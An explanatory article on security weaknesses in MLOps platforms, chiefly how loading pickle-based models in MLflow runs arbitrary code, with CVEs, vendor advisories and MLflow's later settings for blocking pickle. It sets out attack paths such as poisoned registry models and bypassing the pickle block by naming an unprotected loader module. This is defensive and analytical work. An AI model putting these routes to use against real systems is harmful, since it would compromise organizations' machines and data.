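# Inherent and implementation vulnerabilities in MLOps platforms

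## What MLOps platforms do and how researchers divided their flaws in 2024

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of training machine learning models, deploying them and keeping them current, with as much of the routine work automated as possible. An MLOps platform is the software for this work, made up of servers and libraries that train models, track them, store them and serve them to other programs. MLflow, Kubeflow and Metaflow are well-known open-source examples. MLOps borrows from DevOps, in which the people who write a program and the people who run it share one automated process for testing and releasing code. However, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) explains in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a model can get worse after release because of data drift, which happens when new data stops resembling the training data. Teams therefore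 retrain their models, often on a schedule, and put each new one through the same process.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles along that path, including data scientists, who develop the models; data engineers, who look after the data; and MLOps engineers, who oversee the whole operation. Few of these people have a security background. OpenSSF observes that data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than ordinary software developers do.

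### The path of a model

A model usually starts in a pipeline, a program, mostly in Python, that sets out the steps of training. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) compares this with DevOps, since a machine learning team may retrain its model every night if the dataset has changed, much as a software team may rebuild its program every night if the source code has changed. The pipeline code checks for new data or settings, trains a model, evaluates it and, if the model passes, puts it into production. Anyone who can define a pipeline can therefore make the platform run Python of their choosing. Security researchers normally count remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run commands of one's choice on somebody else's machine, among the worst things that can happen to a server, but pipeline servers are designed to let their users do this.

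Data scientists put each version of a finished model into a model registry, a versioned store from which people and servers fetch an organization's models. They compare the versions there, and engineers then promote some of them to production. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) found accounts in which MLOps engineers take over entirely at this point, packaging, releasing and configuring a model that someone else made.

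Developers can put a model into production by embedding it in an application or by running it on a server that answers queries through an API. The second approach is called model serving. Seldon Core, a serving platform, reads a short configuration file that gives the model's type and the address of the model file. It then wraps the model in a container (a package that runs a program with its own separate view of files and processes) and adds a standard API, so the engineer doesn't have to write a web application.

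MLOps platforms tend to set permissions according to how dangerous each step looks. Editing a pipeline plainly means running code, and JFrog argues that it should require high privileges. Uploading a model looks more like uploading a document, so ordinary users are more likely to have permission for it. Adding a new model to a server almost always takes fewer privileges than changing one already there. In *From MLOps to MLOops*, Shachar Menashe, who leads JFrog's security research teams, told the Black Hat conference to treat permission to serve a model as equal to permission to execute code.

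The reason is deserialization, the process of rebuilding a saved model's objects in memory so that a program can use them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) distinguishes formats that store program objects directly, such as Python's built-in pickle format, from formats that describe the model as data, such as JSON. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs while loading it, so a user who seems only to be opening a model may be running a stranger's code.

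A trust boundary is the line between what a program treats as safe and what it must check. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify five trust boundaries in a cloud service for language models. One separates customers who share the same serving software, and another separates the provider from outside suppliers of model files and libraries. Both have counterparts in an ordinary company's MLOps platform. The boundary with suppliers is easier to overlook, because a file from a public website looks like company property once it is in the company's registry.

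When researchers find a vulnerability in a product, it usually gets a patch and a CVE, a numbered public record of that one vulnerability in that one product. Administrators can use the record to check whether their version is affected. CVE-2023-1177, for instance, records a flaw in MLflow that let people execute code remotely without logging in. This process works well for mistakes, but less well when the dangerous behaviour is a documented feature.

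### JFrog's two classes

Menashe presented the study at Black Hat USA in August 2024 and credited the work to Ori Hollander, Natan Nehorai and Uriya Yavnieli. JFrog published a long written version on 20 August. The team had examined each feature of six of the most popular open-source MLOps platforms to see how an attacker inside or outside a company could abuse it. By JFrog's count, the research led to more than 20 CVEs in machine learning vendors' products. Menashe's slides give a total of 20, across 13 components.

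JFrog has a commercial interest here because it sells a platform that stores models and scans them for malicious code, and the written version ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Some of the team's advice points towards that product, but much of it does not, including its recommendations to switch off unused features, turn on authentication, choose file formats that cannot run code, and use picklescan, an open-source scanner. The technical claims are specific enough for others to check.

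The team divided the vulnerabilities it found into two types. Inherent vulnerabilities are, in its words, "caused by the underlying formats and processes used in the target technology", and they occur in code that works as its developers intended. Implementation vulnerabilities are conventional flaws in how developers built a particular platform, and these should get a CVE and a patch.

To explain the first class JFrog invented a small Python function called unjson_and_unpickle. It takes a piece of JSON text, pulls out one field and hands the contents to Python's pickle loader. Anyone who can choose the text can run code on the machine. Should the library that offers this function get a CVE? The general consensus, according to JFrog, is no, and it gives three reasons:

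- Python's own documentation warns that pickle is insecure with untrusted data, and the danger is well known.
- The function has "unpickle" in its name, and the library, one hopes, documents it as unsafe for untrusted input.
- In most cases nobody could fix the function without damaging what the library is for.

The first two reasons are about fair warning and the third is about usefulness. They apply unevenly to machine learning. A data scientist who calls "load_model" or "load_dataset" gets very little warning compared with a programmer who calls something named "unpickle". This is JFrog's main concern. Machine learning is a young field, its users have not yet learned which operations are unsafe with untrusted input, and they will not get a patch or CVE to alert them.

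Malicious models come first among the inherent vulnerabilities. JFrog wrote that most model formats in use can run code on loading, including several unrelated to pickle. It demonstrated this with a file in H5, an older Keras format, that opened the calculator program when loaded. The written version uses the slogan "Models are code!", while Menashe's slide had the more careful "(Some) Models are code", since formats such as Safetensors do not allow code to run on loading. Digregorio and colleagues later examined the documented formats of five popular frameworks and concluded that each has at least one format or setting that allows arbitrary code execution by design.

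Datasets can also carry code that runs automatically. Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can upload models and datasets. By default, its Datasets library would run a Python script from a dataset's repository if the script had the same name as the repository. A user who thought of a dataset as a table of values had no reason to expect this. JFrog found no other library that did the same, and called the problem very rare compared with the equivalent problem in models.

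The third inherent case concerns JupyterLab, a web-based notebook in which data scientists write blocks of code and see the output below each block. That output may contain JavaScript, which the browser runs without isolating it from the rest of the application. Because JupyterLab can run any Python code, a script in the output can add a new block, fill it with Python and run it. Users already run their own code in the notebook, so this becomes serious when an apparently safe operation lets an attacker's script into the output. The JFrog team found such an operation in MLflow's client library, which failed to filter text from a settings file. That flaw was assigned a CVE number, CVE-2024-27132. JFrog lists the whole case as inherent, although the MLflow flaw is an implementation bug by its own definition.

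JFrog listed missing authentication first among implementation vulnerabilities. In the default configuration of Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, anybody who could reach the platform over the network could run code on it. Users were supposed to keep the network trustworthy or add their own login system. JFrog thought they were unlikely to do either. It also conceded that most such cases get no CVE, which fits poorly with the definition of an implementation vulnerability. Vendors and researchers still dispute whether a missing login is a mistake or a deliberate choice.

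Container escape means breaking out of a container to the machine that hosts it. The team uploaded malicious models to two serving platforms to compare what the code could reach. In KServe, each model ran in its own container, so code execution alone gave no access to other models or datasets. An attacker would have needed a further exploit, for example against the Linux kernel. Seldon Core ran all the models in the same container, so a malicious model could copy the others to an outside server or alter them to give users false answers. JFrog called this an escape technique tailored to the platform, which stretches the term somewhat because the attacker doesn't leave the container.

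The last entry in the class, immaturity, is a forecast rather than a vulnerability. JFrog expected many more security problems because the oldest open-source MLOps platforms were only about five years old and AI experts are seldom security experts. As evidence, it compared two years of CVEs, in which MLflow had 15 critical and 23 high-severity records and Jenkins, a mature DevOps server, had 2 and 9. However, CVE counts also rise when more researchers look for vulnerabilities.

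The two classes matter most in combination. In one attack JFrog described, the attacker publishes an attractive model on Hugging Face, and a data scientist downloads and loads it. The model's code finds the data scientist's stored password for the company registry, which the attacker uses to add malicious code to every model there. Any server or colleague that fetches the latest version then runs that code. If the code can find the password, the attacker doesn't need a bug at any step. According to the conference abstract, which tl;dr sec reprinted in *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, attackers could infect an entire organization "even when the platforms are fully patched".

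### Bugs and flaws, an older division

By then, security specialists had been distinguishing coding mistakes from mistakes in design for two decades. In *Software Security* (2004), the software security consultant Gary McGraw separated implementation bugs, such as buffer overflows (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory), from design flaws, such as inconsistent error handling. Code review finds bugs, but finding flaws requires thinking about the whole design. McGraw complained that the industry neglected this, even though flaws caused about half of all security defects. Ten years later, a group convened by the IEEE Computer Society kept the same terms. Its report, *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), defines a bug as an implementation-level problem and a flaw as the result of a mistake or oversight in design.

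One of McGraw's examples closely resembles JFrog's leading inherent vulnerability, malicious models, whose files can contain code that runs when the model is loaded. His column *How Flawed Is Microsoft?* (2006) discusses Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s whose files could contain code that ran while the computer decoded the picture. Microsoft had included this feature on purpose, and attackers used it to install spyware and worse. Some experts estimated that a million or more computers were compromised.

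McGraw called it a flaw and blamed the designers for never asking what an attacker would do with the feature. JFrog calls it "inherent", which doesn't blame the designers. In the unpickle example, JFrog says that the library has no vulnerability to fix and that users must know the danger. Calling the problem a flaw gives a reason to redesign the feature, while calling it inherent mostly gives a reason to warn people.

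JFrog's "implementation vulnerability" is also a much broader category than McGraw's "bug". It includes missing authentication, which Arce and colleagues treat as a matter of design. Seldon Core's use of a single container for all models was also an architectural decision. A model file that runs code, which JFrog classes as an inherent vulnerability, breaks another rule in the 2014 list, that programs should keep data separate from instructions and never take instructions from untrusted sources. By the older standard, nearly everything JFrog found in both classes is a design flaw, with the clear exception of the unfiltered text in MLflow.

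The older distinction between bugs and flaws was also blurry. On a mailing list for secure programming, Steven Christey of MITRE, in *Harvard vs. von Neumann* (2007), agreed with another contributor that specification and implementation are relative, since the implementation at one level is the specification for the level below. Pickle is a similar case. Its behaviour is a given for any platform that adopts it, but the platform's developers still chose to adopt it. Gunnar Peterson's practical remark in *Bugs and flaws* (2006) has held up best from the old debate: a bug can and should be fixed where it is, while a flaw may have to be countered at some other level of the system.

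### What decides the remedy

JFrog's label is a reasonable first guide to whether a flaw will be patched, but the details of the case matter more in deciding what to do.

Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can write a model file and get it to a victim, but who has no access to the victim's machine and cannot choose the settings used to load the file. A safe default gives strong protection against this attacker. An insider with a legitimate account on a pipeline server, however, may already be allowed to run code there. A new way of running code then gains them nothing unless it reaches files, passwords or other people's models that their account could not.

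Two files that do identical damage can be classified differently, depending on what the developers promised. Pickle's documentation warns that loading a file can run arbitrary code. Keras, by contrast, offered a "safe mode" for loading models, and Skops, a library for storing scikit-learn models, advertised secure persistence. Digregorio and colleagues found six ways to run code through these two tools, and all six received CVEs.

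Removing code execution would make a pipeline server useless but would have little effect on a model that consists of numbers in a standard arrangement. Many cases lie in between. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 2 to 4 percent of models on sites such as Hugging Face require custom code, but that is still about 45,000 repositories whose code runs when somebody loads the model. Banning custom code would stop the malicious repositories but also break the legitimate ones.

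The least disruptive remedy is a patch that keeps the feature, which is possible when no user needs the dangerous behaviour. For example, if MLflow filters the text from a settings file before showing it in a notebook, an attacker's script does not run and every legitimate settings file works as before.

Changing a default or file format removes some function. About two months before JFrog's publication, Hugging Face released version 2.20.0 of Datasets, which runs a repository's script only if the user sets an explicit flag. People who relied on the scripts had to change their code. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a setting that loads only a model's learned numbers, so users must get the model's definition from somewhere else. Digregorio and colleagues point out that if the definition comes from a stranger, it poses the same problem. Still, the Datasets release shows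 that an "inherent" weakness can be changed, and JFrog's statement that no patches exist for such weaknesses was already a little too strong when it appeared.

The remaining defense is isolation, which means running the code where it can reach few files, passwords, networks or other users' work. It suits pipelines and serving platforms that must accept models containing code. It applies Peterson's countermeasure at another level, since the model format remains as dangerous as before. KServe did better than Seldon Core in JFrog's tests because it uses separate compartments instead of a shared container. Isolation depends on the software that enforces it. JFrog notes that any Linux kernel flaw that lets a local user gain full privileges also lets code escape a container, so operators who rely on isolation still need to install patches.

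## How loading a model runs code in MLflow

JFrog put malicious models first among the inherent vulnerabilities. MLflow is a useful example because its source code and documentation are public, so anyone can trace a model from the person who saves it to the person who loads it. Many MLflow models contain pickle files, which can run code when they are loaded.

### Pickle files as lists of instructions

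Python's pickle module saves an object as a list of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding it. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) calls the whole list a "pickle program".

A small interpreter runs the pickle program. It uses a stack, a pile of values that grows and shrinks at the top (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). One instruction adds a number to the stack, another adds a piece of text, and others build objects from values already there. When the program ends, the value on top is the loaded object.

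That is enough for numbers, text and lists. A trained model, however, is usually an object of some class, such as scikit-learn's decision tree, and a class consists of code. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module, the file contains the name of the class, the name of the module that defines it, and the object's data, but not the code of the class. Whoever loads the file must have the same module, which Python imports during loading. A library's developers can therefore fix a bug in a class while users go on loading objects they saved earlier.

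Pickle instructions can also import and call functions. The GLOBAL instruction imports a function by name and puts it on the stack. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickle models, describes how the REDUCE instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. The result goes back on the stack and becomes part of the object being loaded.

A programmer can choose a function for Python to call when it loads an object by giving the object's class a `__reduce__` method. Python runs this method when it saves the object. The method returns a function and some arguments, and Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, Python imports that function and calls it on their machine. Kellas and colleagues give a harmless example, a class for a large table of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Its `__reduce__`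 method names a function that reads the weights from a separate file, and Python calls that function on loading to restore the table.

Python does not check that the function has anything to do with building objects. Python's documentation demonstrates this with a hand-written pickle of 35 bytes. Like the table of weights, the pickle consists of a function's name and an argument. The function is `os.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and the argument is a command that prints "hello world". The attacker doesn't need to get any code onto the victim's machine beforehand, because `os.system` comes with Python.

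Removing the feature would make pickle much less useful. The documentation gives another example, an object that keeps its place in an open text file. Python cannot save an open file, so when it loads the object, the object's own code reopens the file and reads forward to the right line. Real models also depend on such calls. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them, at least one model used functions or classes that PyTorch's restricted loader does not allow, many of them from ordinary libraries such as NumPy.

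Unlike pickle, JSON can represent only some of Python's built-in types and no custom classes, but loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. Pickle's flexibility makes it convenient for almost any Python object but also makes it insecure, according to the documentation of skops, a library that avoids pickle.

MLflow often uses a variant of pickle called cloudpickle, which writes the same file format. Ordinary pickle saves a function only by name, so whoever loads the file must be able to import the module that contains it. Data scientists write many functions in notebooks, where nobody else can import them, so cloudpickle saves the code in the file. Legitimate cloudpickle files therefore also contain their authors' code, and the presence of code in a model is weak evidence of an attack.

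### One scikit-learn model, from one user to another

Suppose a data scientist trains a scikit-learn model and logs it with `mlflow.sklearn.log_model` so that a colleague can use it. Logging a model saves it as part of the record of a training run, usually on a shared tracking server. In 2024 this function saved models with cloudpickle by default. MLflow's current documentation gives skops as the default, although automatic logging, which saves models without a separate call, still defaults to cloudpickle.

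MLflow saves a model as a directory. In an example from MLflow's documentation, the directory contains the model in `model.pkl`, three files listing the Python packages it needs, and `MLmodel`, a short text file that describes how to load it. If the data scientist also gives the model a name in the registry, MLflow creates a numbered version under that name.

The colleague can load the model with one line of code, using only its name and version number. They pass an address such as `models:/HousePrices/1` to `mlflow.sklearn.load_model`, and MLflow downloads the directory to their machine. It then opens `model.pkl` and passes the contents to the pickle or cloudpickle loader, depending on how the data scientist saved the model. The loader runs the instructions in the file and returns a working model.

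HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI, published an advisory on 4 June 2024, *Cloudpickle and Pickle Load on Sklearn Model Load Leading to Code Execution*, that shows how an attacker could use this path. The attacker adds a malicious object to the constructor of the ElasticNet class, then trains a genuine ElasticNet model, which is a kind of linear regression. The constructor, the code that sets up a new object, runs on the attacker's machine and attaches the malicious object to the model. When the attacker logs the model, MLflow saves the instructions for rebuilding that object in the file with the rest of the model. Those instructions run when the victim loads the model, even though Python usually skips the constructor when loading a pickle.

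The attacker logs the model and the victim loads it using MLflow's normal functions. Because the rest of the model is real, it may still make sensible predictions, and the victim may have no reason to suspect anything. In several of HiddenLayer's demonstrations, the hidden command only sent four network pings, but it could have been any command the victim's account could run.

The tracking server only stores the model directory and serves it to clients. The code runs on whichever machine calls the loading function. The vulnerable function is in MLflow's Python library, so upgrading the tracking server does not update the copies of the library on users' laptops.

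### Flavors and the generic loader

MLflow supports many machine learning libraries, and each saves models in its own way. MLflow has a handler, called a flavor, for each type of model. Each flavor, such as the ones for scikit-learn and PyTorch, has functions for saving and loading models.

A deployment tool would be tedious to write if it had to deal with every flavor separately. MLflow therefore has a generic flavor called `python_function`, or PyFunc for short. It presents any Python model as an object with a `predict` method, so a tool can use the model without knowing which library made it. All the built-in flavors also save their models in this form. The `MLmodel` file of a scikit-learn model lists both ways of loading it, roughly like this:

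```
flavors:
  sklearn:
    pickled_model: model.pkl
  python_function:
    loader_module: mlflow.sklearn
```

The last line names the Python module that will load the model, in this case MLflow's own scikit-learn module. In Microsoft's equivalent documentation example for fastai, a deep learning library, the line names `mlflow.fastai`. The loader reads this name from the model's directory, so the model's author chooses the module.

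According to the source code of MLflow version 3.3.2, the generic loader first reads the `MLmodel` file. If the file mentions a directory of code packaged with the model, the loader adds that directory to the places where Python looks for modules. It then imports the module named in `loader_module` and calls that module's `_load_pyfunc` function with the location of the model's data. The loader uses the function's return value as the model.

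A model packaged this way can include its own loader. MLflow's documentation describes this as a feature for models that do not fit any built-in flavor, and recommends it to people who want to keep the model's logic as readable code instead of a saved Python object. But importing a Python module runs the code in it. An attacker could put a malicious module in the model's code directory and name it in the `MLmodel` file, without using pickle. MLflow would run that code before reading any of the model's data.

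Loading a model can run its author's code even when `loader_module` is set to a trusted module. MLflow puts the model's packaged code at the front of Python's search path, so Python looks there before the installed libraries. If the trusted module imports something that Python has not yet loaded, and the model's author has supplied a file with the same name, Python can load the author's file instead.

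MLflow's developers now treat loading a model with the generic loader as running the model's code, whatever the model contains. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* describes a setting, introduced in version 3.18.0, that prevents code supplied by a model from running. When this setting is on, the generic loader rejects every model.

### HiddenLayer's advisories of June 2024

The scikit-learn case was one of several that HiddenLayer published on the same day. HiddenLayer researchers Kieran Evans and Kasimir Schulz reviewed MLflow's flavors and found seven that passed part of a model to a pickle loader. These account for eight CVEs because the scikit-learn function has separate branches for pickle and cloudpickle and received two numbers. The same report covers two further CVEs, for recipes and project files, which attackers exploit differently.

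| CVE | Flavor | Function the user calls | Function that loads the file | First affected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37052, CVE-2024-37053 | scikit-learn | `mlflow.sklearn.load_model` | `_load_model_from_local_file` | 1.1.0 |
| CVE-2024-37054 | PyFunc | `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model` | `_load_context_model_and_signature` (`_load_pyfunc` in HiddenLayer's summary) | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-37055 | pmdarima | `mlflow.pmdarima.load_model` | `_load_model` | 1.24.0 |
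| CVE-2024-37056 | LightGBM, scikit-learn type | `mlflow.lightgbm.load_model` | `_load_model` | 1.23.0 |
| CVE-2024-37057 | TensorFlow Keras | `mlflow.tensorflow.load_model` | `_load_custom_objects` | 2.0.0rc0 |
| CVE-2024-37058 | LangChain AgentExecutor | `mlflow.langchain.load_model` | `_load_from_pickle` | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37059 | PyTorch | `mlflow.pytorch.load_model` | `_load_model` | 0.5.0 |

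The PyTorch case is the oldest and dates from a release before MLflow version 1. The LangChain case dates from version 2.5.0. Each time MLflow's developers added support for a new library, they used pickle for whatever the library could not easily save another way.

The pickle can be in a file that a user wouldn't think to check. For TensorFlow, it is in a separate file of "custom objects", which holds functions that the model needs but TensorFlow doesn't provide. Somebody could inspect the network itself, find nothing wrong, and still run the attacker's code by loading the directory. LightGBM, a library for decision trees, has two kinds of model. MLflow's function uses LightGBM's own file format for one kind and cloudpickle for the kind that follows scikit-learn's conventions. MLflow's PyTorch flavor calls `torch.load`, PyTorch's own loading function, which then calls the pickle loader.

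Some attacks take more preparation than others. For pmdarima, a time series forecasting library, the attacker also has to edit MLflow's saving function so that it pickles the altered model. In the LangChain demonstration, the attacker changes the code that saves the tools of an agent (a language model program that can call other functions). The attacker makes all these changes on their own machine, where nobody can prevent them, and the attacks work even if the victim's copy of MLflow is unmodified.

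HiddenLayer scored each of these cases 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, and gives the attacker extensive access to the victim's data and machine. It also assumes that a user has to load the model and that the attacker needs no privileges beforehand. Assuming no privileges is reasonable for a file on a public website or a tracking server without a login. It is less reasonable for a company registry with access control, where the attacker would first need an account that can add models.

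HiddenLayer reported the problems on 20 December 2023 and sent several reminders before MLflow acknowledged the report on 27 February 2024. HiddenLayer's deadline for a response and a patch passed on 19 March, and it published its findings in June. The advisories list the first affected version for each problem but no fixed version. People still disagree over whether a loader that works as intended should get a CVE. The code excerpts HiddenLayer published support its technical findings, because they show MLflow calling pickle loaders on files that an attacker can write.

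### Formats other than pickle

Dropping pickle would help MLflow, but other formats can run code too, as JFrog's H5 file did. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets users write a layer as an arbitrary Python function, called a Lambda layer, so a saved network may have to include code. JFrog's file stored the command that opened the calculator as encoded, compiled Python.

JFrog sorted formats into those that can run code on loading and those that cannot, but Kellas and colleagues prefer a scale that rates a format as more dangerous the more kinds of operation it allows during loading. Pickle is the most dangerous because it allows nearly anything, while Safetensors is the least dangerous because it stores only the weights and independent auditors have examined it. TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, fall in between. Researchers have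 found operations in both that attackers could misuse in particular settings, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks. The scale is more accurate than JFrog's two categories, though an organization deciding which files to accept will probably still want a yes or no for each format.

Attackers have mostly used pickle, which Kellas and colleagues report is the format of almost all malicious models on Hugging Face. Legitimate pickle files are also still common there. In March 2025, about 45 percent of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model, and 21 percent had models in no other format. Repositories with pickle models had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. That total overstates how many people load pickle files, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors,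 but repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million.

MLflow packages a model as a directory. A Safetensors file in that directory is harmless to read, but the generic loader also reads the `MLmodel` file, which can name a module supplied by the model's author for the loader to import. Models From Code, introduced in version 2.12.2, also runs code on loading. It saves certain kinds of model as a Python script instead of using pickle. The script still needs review because loading the model runs it, but a person can review a script much more easily than a pickle file.

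### Loading on a laptop and on a server

JFrog described separate attacks for the two places where people load models. The first happens on a user's own machine, and JFrog associated it with registries such as MLflow, Weights & Biases and ZenML. The malicious code can access whatever the data scientist's account can access, but the attacker first has to persuade somebody to load the model.

The second takes place on a server, and JFrog associated it with Seldon Core and KServe. The attacker, who is already inside the organization or has an account with a cloud service, uploads a model for the server to run. The model's code gets whatever access the serving process has, which may include customers' queries but not necessarily anyone's personal files. The server loads the model as part of deployment, so no victim has to choose it when it runs.

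The command `mlflow models serve`, which starts a server for a model, uses the same generic loader that a data scientist would use in a notebook. MLflow's integration with Apache Spark, a system that spreads a calculation over many machines, also uses this loader. With Spark, the model's code can run on the cluster's machines, which may have access to far more data than a laptop.

MLflow can also start a model in its own Python environment. It installs the packages listed in the model's files, then launches a small server on the same machine. This helps in the common case where a model needs older versions of a library than the user has. It is not a security measure, because the new process still runs on the user's machine and the model's author chooses which packages are installed.

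### Why fixing one loader leaves the problem

A malicious model gives an outsider all the permissions of the victim's account. It also lets an employee who can add models to the registry, but has no access to colleagues' laptops or production servers, run code on any of those machines that loads the model. The administrator probably did not intend to allow this.

According to its documentation, MLflow saves and restores a custom model as a Python class with all its attributes, and its loader does this. The loader restores a malicious attribute the same way as a legitimate one. MLflow's current description of the scikit-learn flavor also repeats Python's warning about pickle and extends it to cloudpickle. Users may miss the warning, which is a good reason for a safer default but does not make the loader's behavior a coding mistake.

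Legitimate users also need to run code when a model loads, because they save custom processing steps, functions from notebooks and loaders for unusual libraries. MLflow's developers could replace the pickle call in the scikit-learn function, but users who depend on it would be unable to load their existing models, and the other six flavors in HiddenLayer's report would work as before. The change also wouldn't make the file safer, since anyone who opened the same `model.pkl` with Python's own loader would still run whatever it contains.

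A more careful patch would keep pickle but limit the functions it may call. Python's documentation gives an example that allows five harmless built-in types and rejects everything else. A list that short would reject practically every machine learning model. A longer list has to suit each library, and each addition needs checking, because a function that looks harmless may be able to call a dangerous one. *DITTO* describes how inspecting a file for suspicious names can also miss a dangerous function, because pickle allows the file to refer to it by a number, which Python looks up in a table on the machine, instead of by name.

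The documentation also suggests signing pickle files so that users can detect changes made after a trusted person saved them. In a company registry, this would prevent anyone without the signing key from altering a stored model unnoticed. It would not protect users from a malicious model signed by an authorized employee, whether the employee knew it was malicious or had carelessly downloaded it from a public website.

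A later MLflow bug is a useful comparison because a patch could fix it. According to the *CVE-2026-4137* record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, versions before 3.11.0 created some temporary directories that every user of the machine could write to, and directories for downloaded models that every member of the owner's group could write to. Another user could alter a cloudpickle file there to run code when the victim loaded the model. According to a comment in the source code of version 3.3.2, the developers had loosened the permissions on the model directories so that Spark could see the files. Stricter permissions prevent another user on the same machine from swapping the file after the download, but they don't protect against a model that was already malicious when its author logged it.

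## Settings and file formats that stop models and datasets from running code

During 2026, MLflow's developers tried to make code execution on loading optional. They added settings that let administrators make MLflow refuse dangerous models, and they promoted file formats that those settings could allow. While MLflow accepted every pickle file, running untrusted code from one was expected behavior. After the developers promised that a setting would block pickle files, a loader that opened one anyway had a bug that could be patched.

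### The pickle setting

The first setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`, is an environment variable, a value that a program reads from the system it runs on. According to SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*, MLflow's developers introduced it as a safety switch after a series of advisories about remote code execution. It existed by version 3.11.1, which MLflow released on 7 April 2026. MLflow's announcement mentions "improved controls" for people who set the variable to false.

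When the variable is false, MLflow should raise an error instead of loading a model saved with pickle or cloudpickle. The default is true, so MLflow still loads these models unless an administrator changes the setting.

The variable affects only the process that reads it, so an administrator has to set it on every laptop, notebook server and production machine that loads models, not just on the tracking server.

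### What skops and pt2 cost the user

Blocking pickle is practical only if users can save their models another way. Version 3.11.1 promoted the skops format for scikit-learn models and the pt2 format for PyTorch models.

A skops file, like a pickle file, names the types of object in a model, but the skops loader checks those types against a list of trusted ones before it builds anything. The list has included all of scikit-learn's own model classes since skops version 0.4, and later versions added many functions from NumPy and SciPy. If the file contains any other type, loading fails until the user approves that type by name. Users could once skip this step by passing `trusted=True`, but the skops developers removed that option in version 0.10 to encourage people to inspect a file before loading it.

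Most ordinary scikit-learn models need no approval, but pipelines with a custom processing step do, as do LightGBM models that follow scikit-learn's conventions. In one MLflow example, the user has to list three types to save a single LightGBM classifier.

MLflow also changes who approves the types. In skops, the person who loads the file decides which types to trust. In MLflow, the user passes the list to `log_model` or `save_model` when saving, and MLflow's function reference shows no matching argument for `load_model`, so the person loading the model appears to depend on the author's list. This is convenient between colleagues who trust each other, but it weakens the check against a malicious author, who can list any types needed for an attack. MLflow's documentation refers to "explicitly reviewed" types, but the person loading the model may never see the list.

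The default list of trusted types has also become stricter. Version 0.15 of skops removed two internal types that hold the structure of decision trees. The loader can confirm that an object has a trusted type, but it does not check the raw data inside. A tree stores numbers that point to its own branches, and a false number can make scikit-learn read outside the tree's memory and crash when it makes a prediction. The previous release had added more internal types from gradient boosting models to the list so that users would not have to approve them. MLflow's own example of the skops format saves a decision tree without a list of trusted types, which may not be enough with newer versions of skops.

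The drawbacks are larger for PyTorch. To make a pt2 file, PyTorch traces the model's operations and saves them as a graph, together with the weights. The user has to supply an example input for the tracing, and the saved model accepts only tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The format does not support models already in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for running models without Python. PyTorch also cannot move the weights to different hardware after loading. A model saved from the first graphics processor in one machine has to load onto the first graphics processor in another, so a team that trains on graphics processors cannot serve that saved model on cheaper ordinary processors. MLflow's developers still plan to make pt2 the default for PyTorch, which they call a breaking change. Users can avoid it by explicitly choosing pickle.

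A pt2 file can also contain pickled data, because PyTorch's function for loading the format opens parts of the archive with its unrestricted pickle loader. When an administrator has blocked pickle, MLflow therefore checks the archive before loading it, and refuses the model if PyTorch's restricted loader, which accepts only tensors and simple containers, would reject any record. According to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*, the developers added this check in version 3.17.0, on 7 October 2026. MLflow had announced "Pickle-Free Models" in the title of its 3.11.1 post in April, so anyone who blocked pickle and moved to pt2 then was less protected than that title implied until the check was added six months later.

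MLflow's documentation is inconsistent about whether skops is already the default format for scikit-learn models. According to a notice at the top of the page on pickle-free formats, these formats will become the default "in an upcoming MLflow release". But further down the same page, and in the function reference, skops is already described as the default for scikit-learn. The 3.17.0 release notes also suggest that the default has changed, since they include a tutorial updated for skops and a fix to "preserve backward-compatible serialization defaults for Databricks", which would have been unnecessary otherwise. Skops is therefore very probably the default now when a user saves a scikit-learn model with an explicit call, with exceptions for Databricks and automatic logging. A user who needs to be certain can specify the format in the call.

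### Loaders that ignored the setting

MLflow's flavor for statsmodels, a Python library for statistical models, loads a saved model by calling the library's `load_pickle` function, which passes the file to Python's pickle loader. MLflow's scikit-learn flavor checked the new setting before unpickling a file, but the statsmodels flavor did not. An administrator who set the variable to false could still run an attacker's code by loading a statsmodels model.

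The unprotected statsmodels loader put people at risk even if they had never trained a statsmodels model. The generic PyFunc loader imports whichever module the `MLmodel` file names, so an attacker could name MLflow's statsmodels module in that file and put a malicious pickle file next to it. If statsmodels was installed, MLflow would use the unprotected loader. Checks in the popular flavors therefore gave little protection, because an attacker could choose a flavor without them.

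Version 3.15.0, released on 31 July 2026, added the missing check by copying the few lines that the scikit-learn flavor already had. SecureLayer7 credits the report to B-Step62, a regular contributor to MLflow's code. For people who could not upgrade, SecureLayer7 recommended setting the variable to false and limiting who can upload model files. Mend.io, a company that tracks vulnerabilities in open-source software, published its own record, *WS-2026-0057* (2026), on 1 September.

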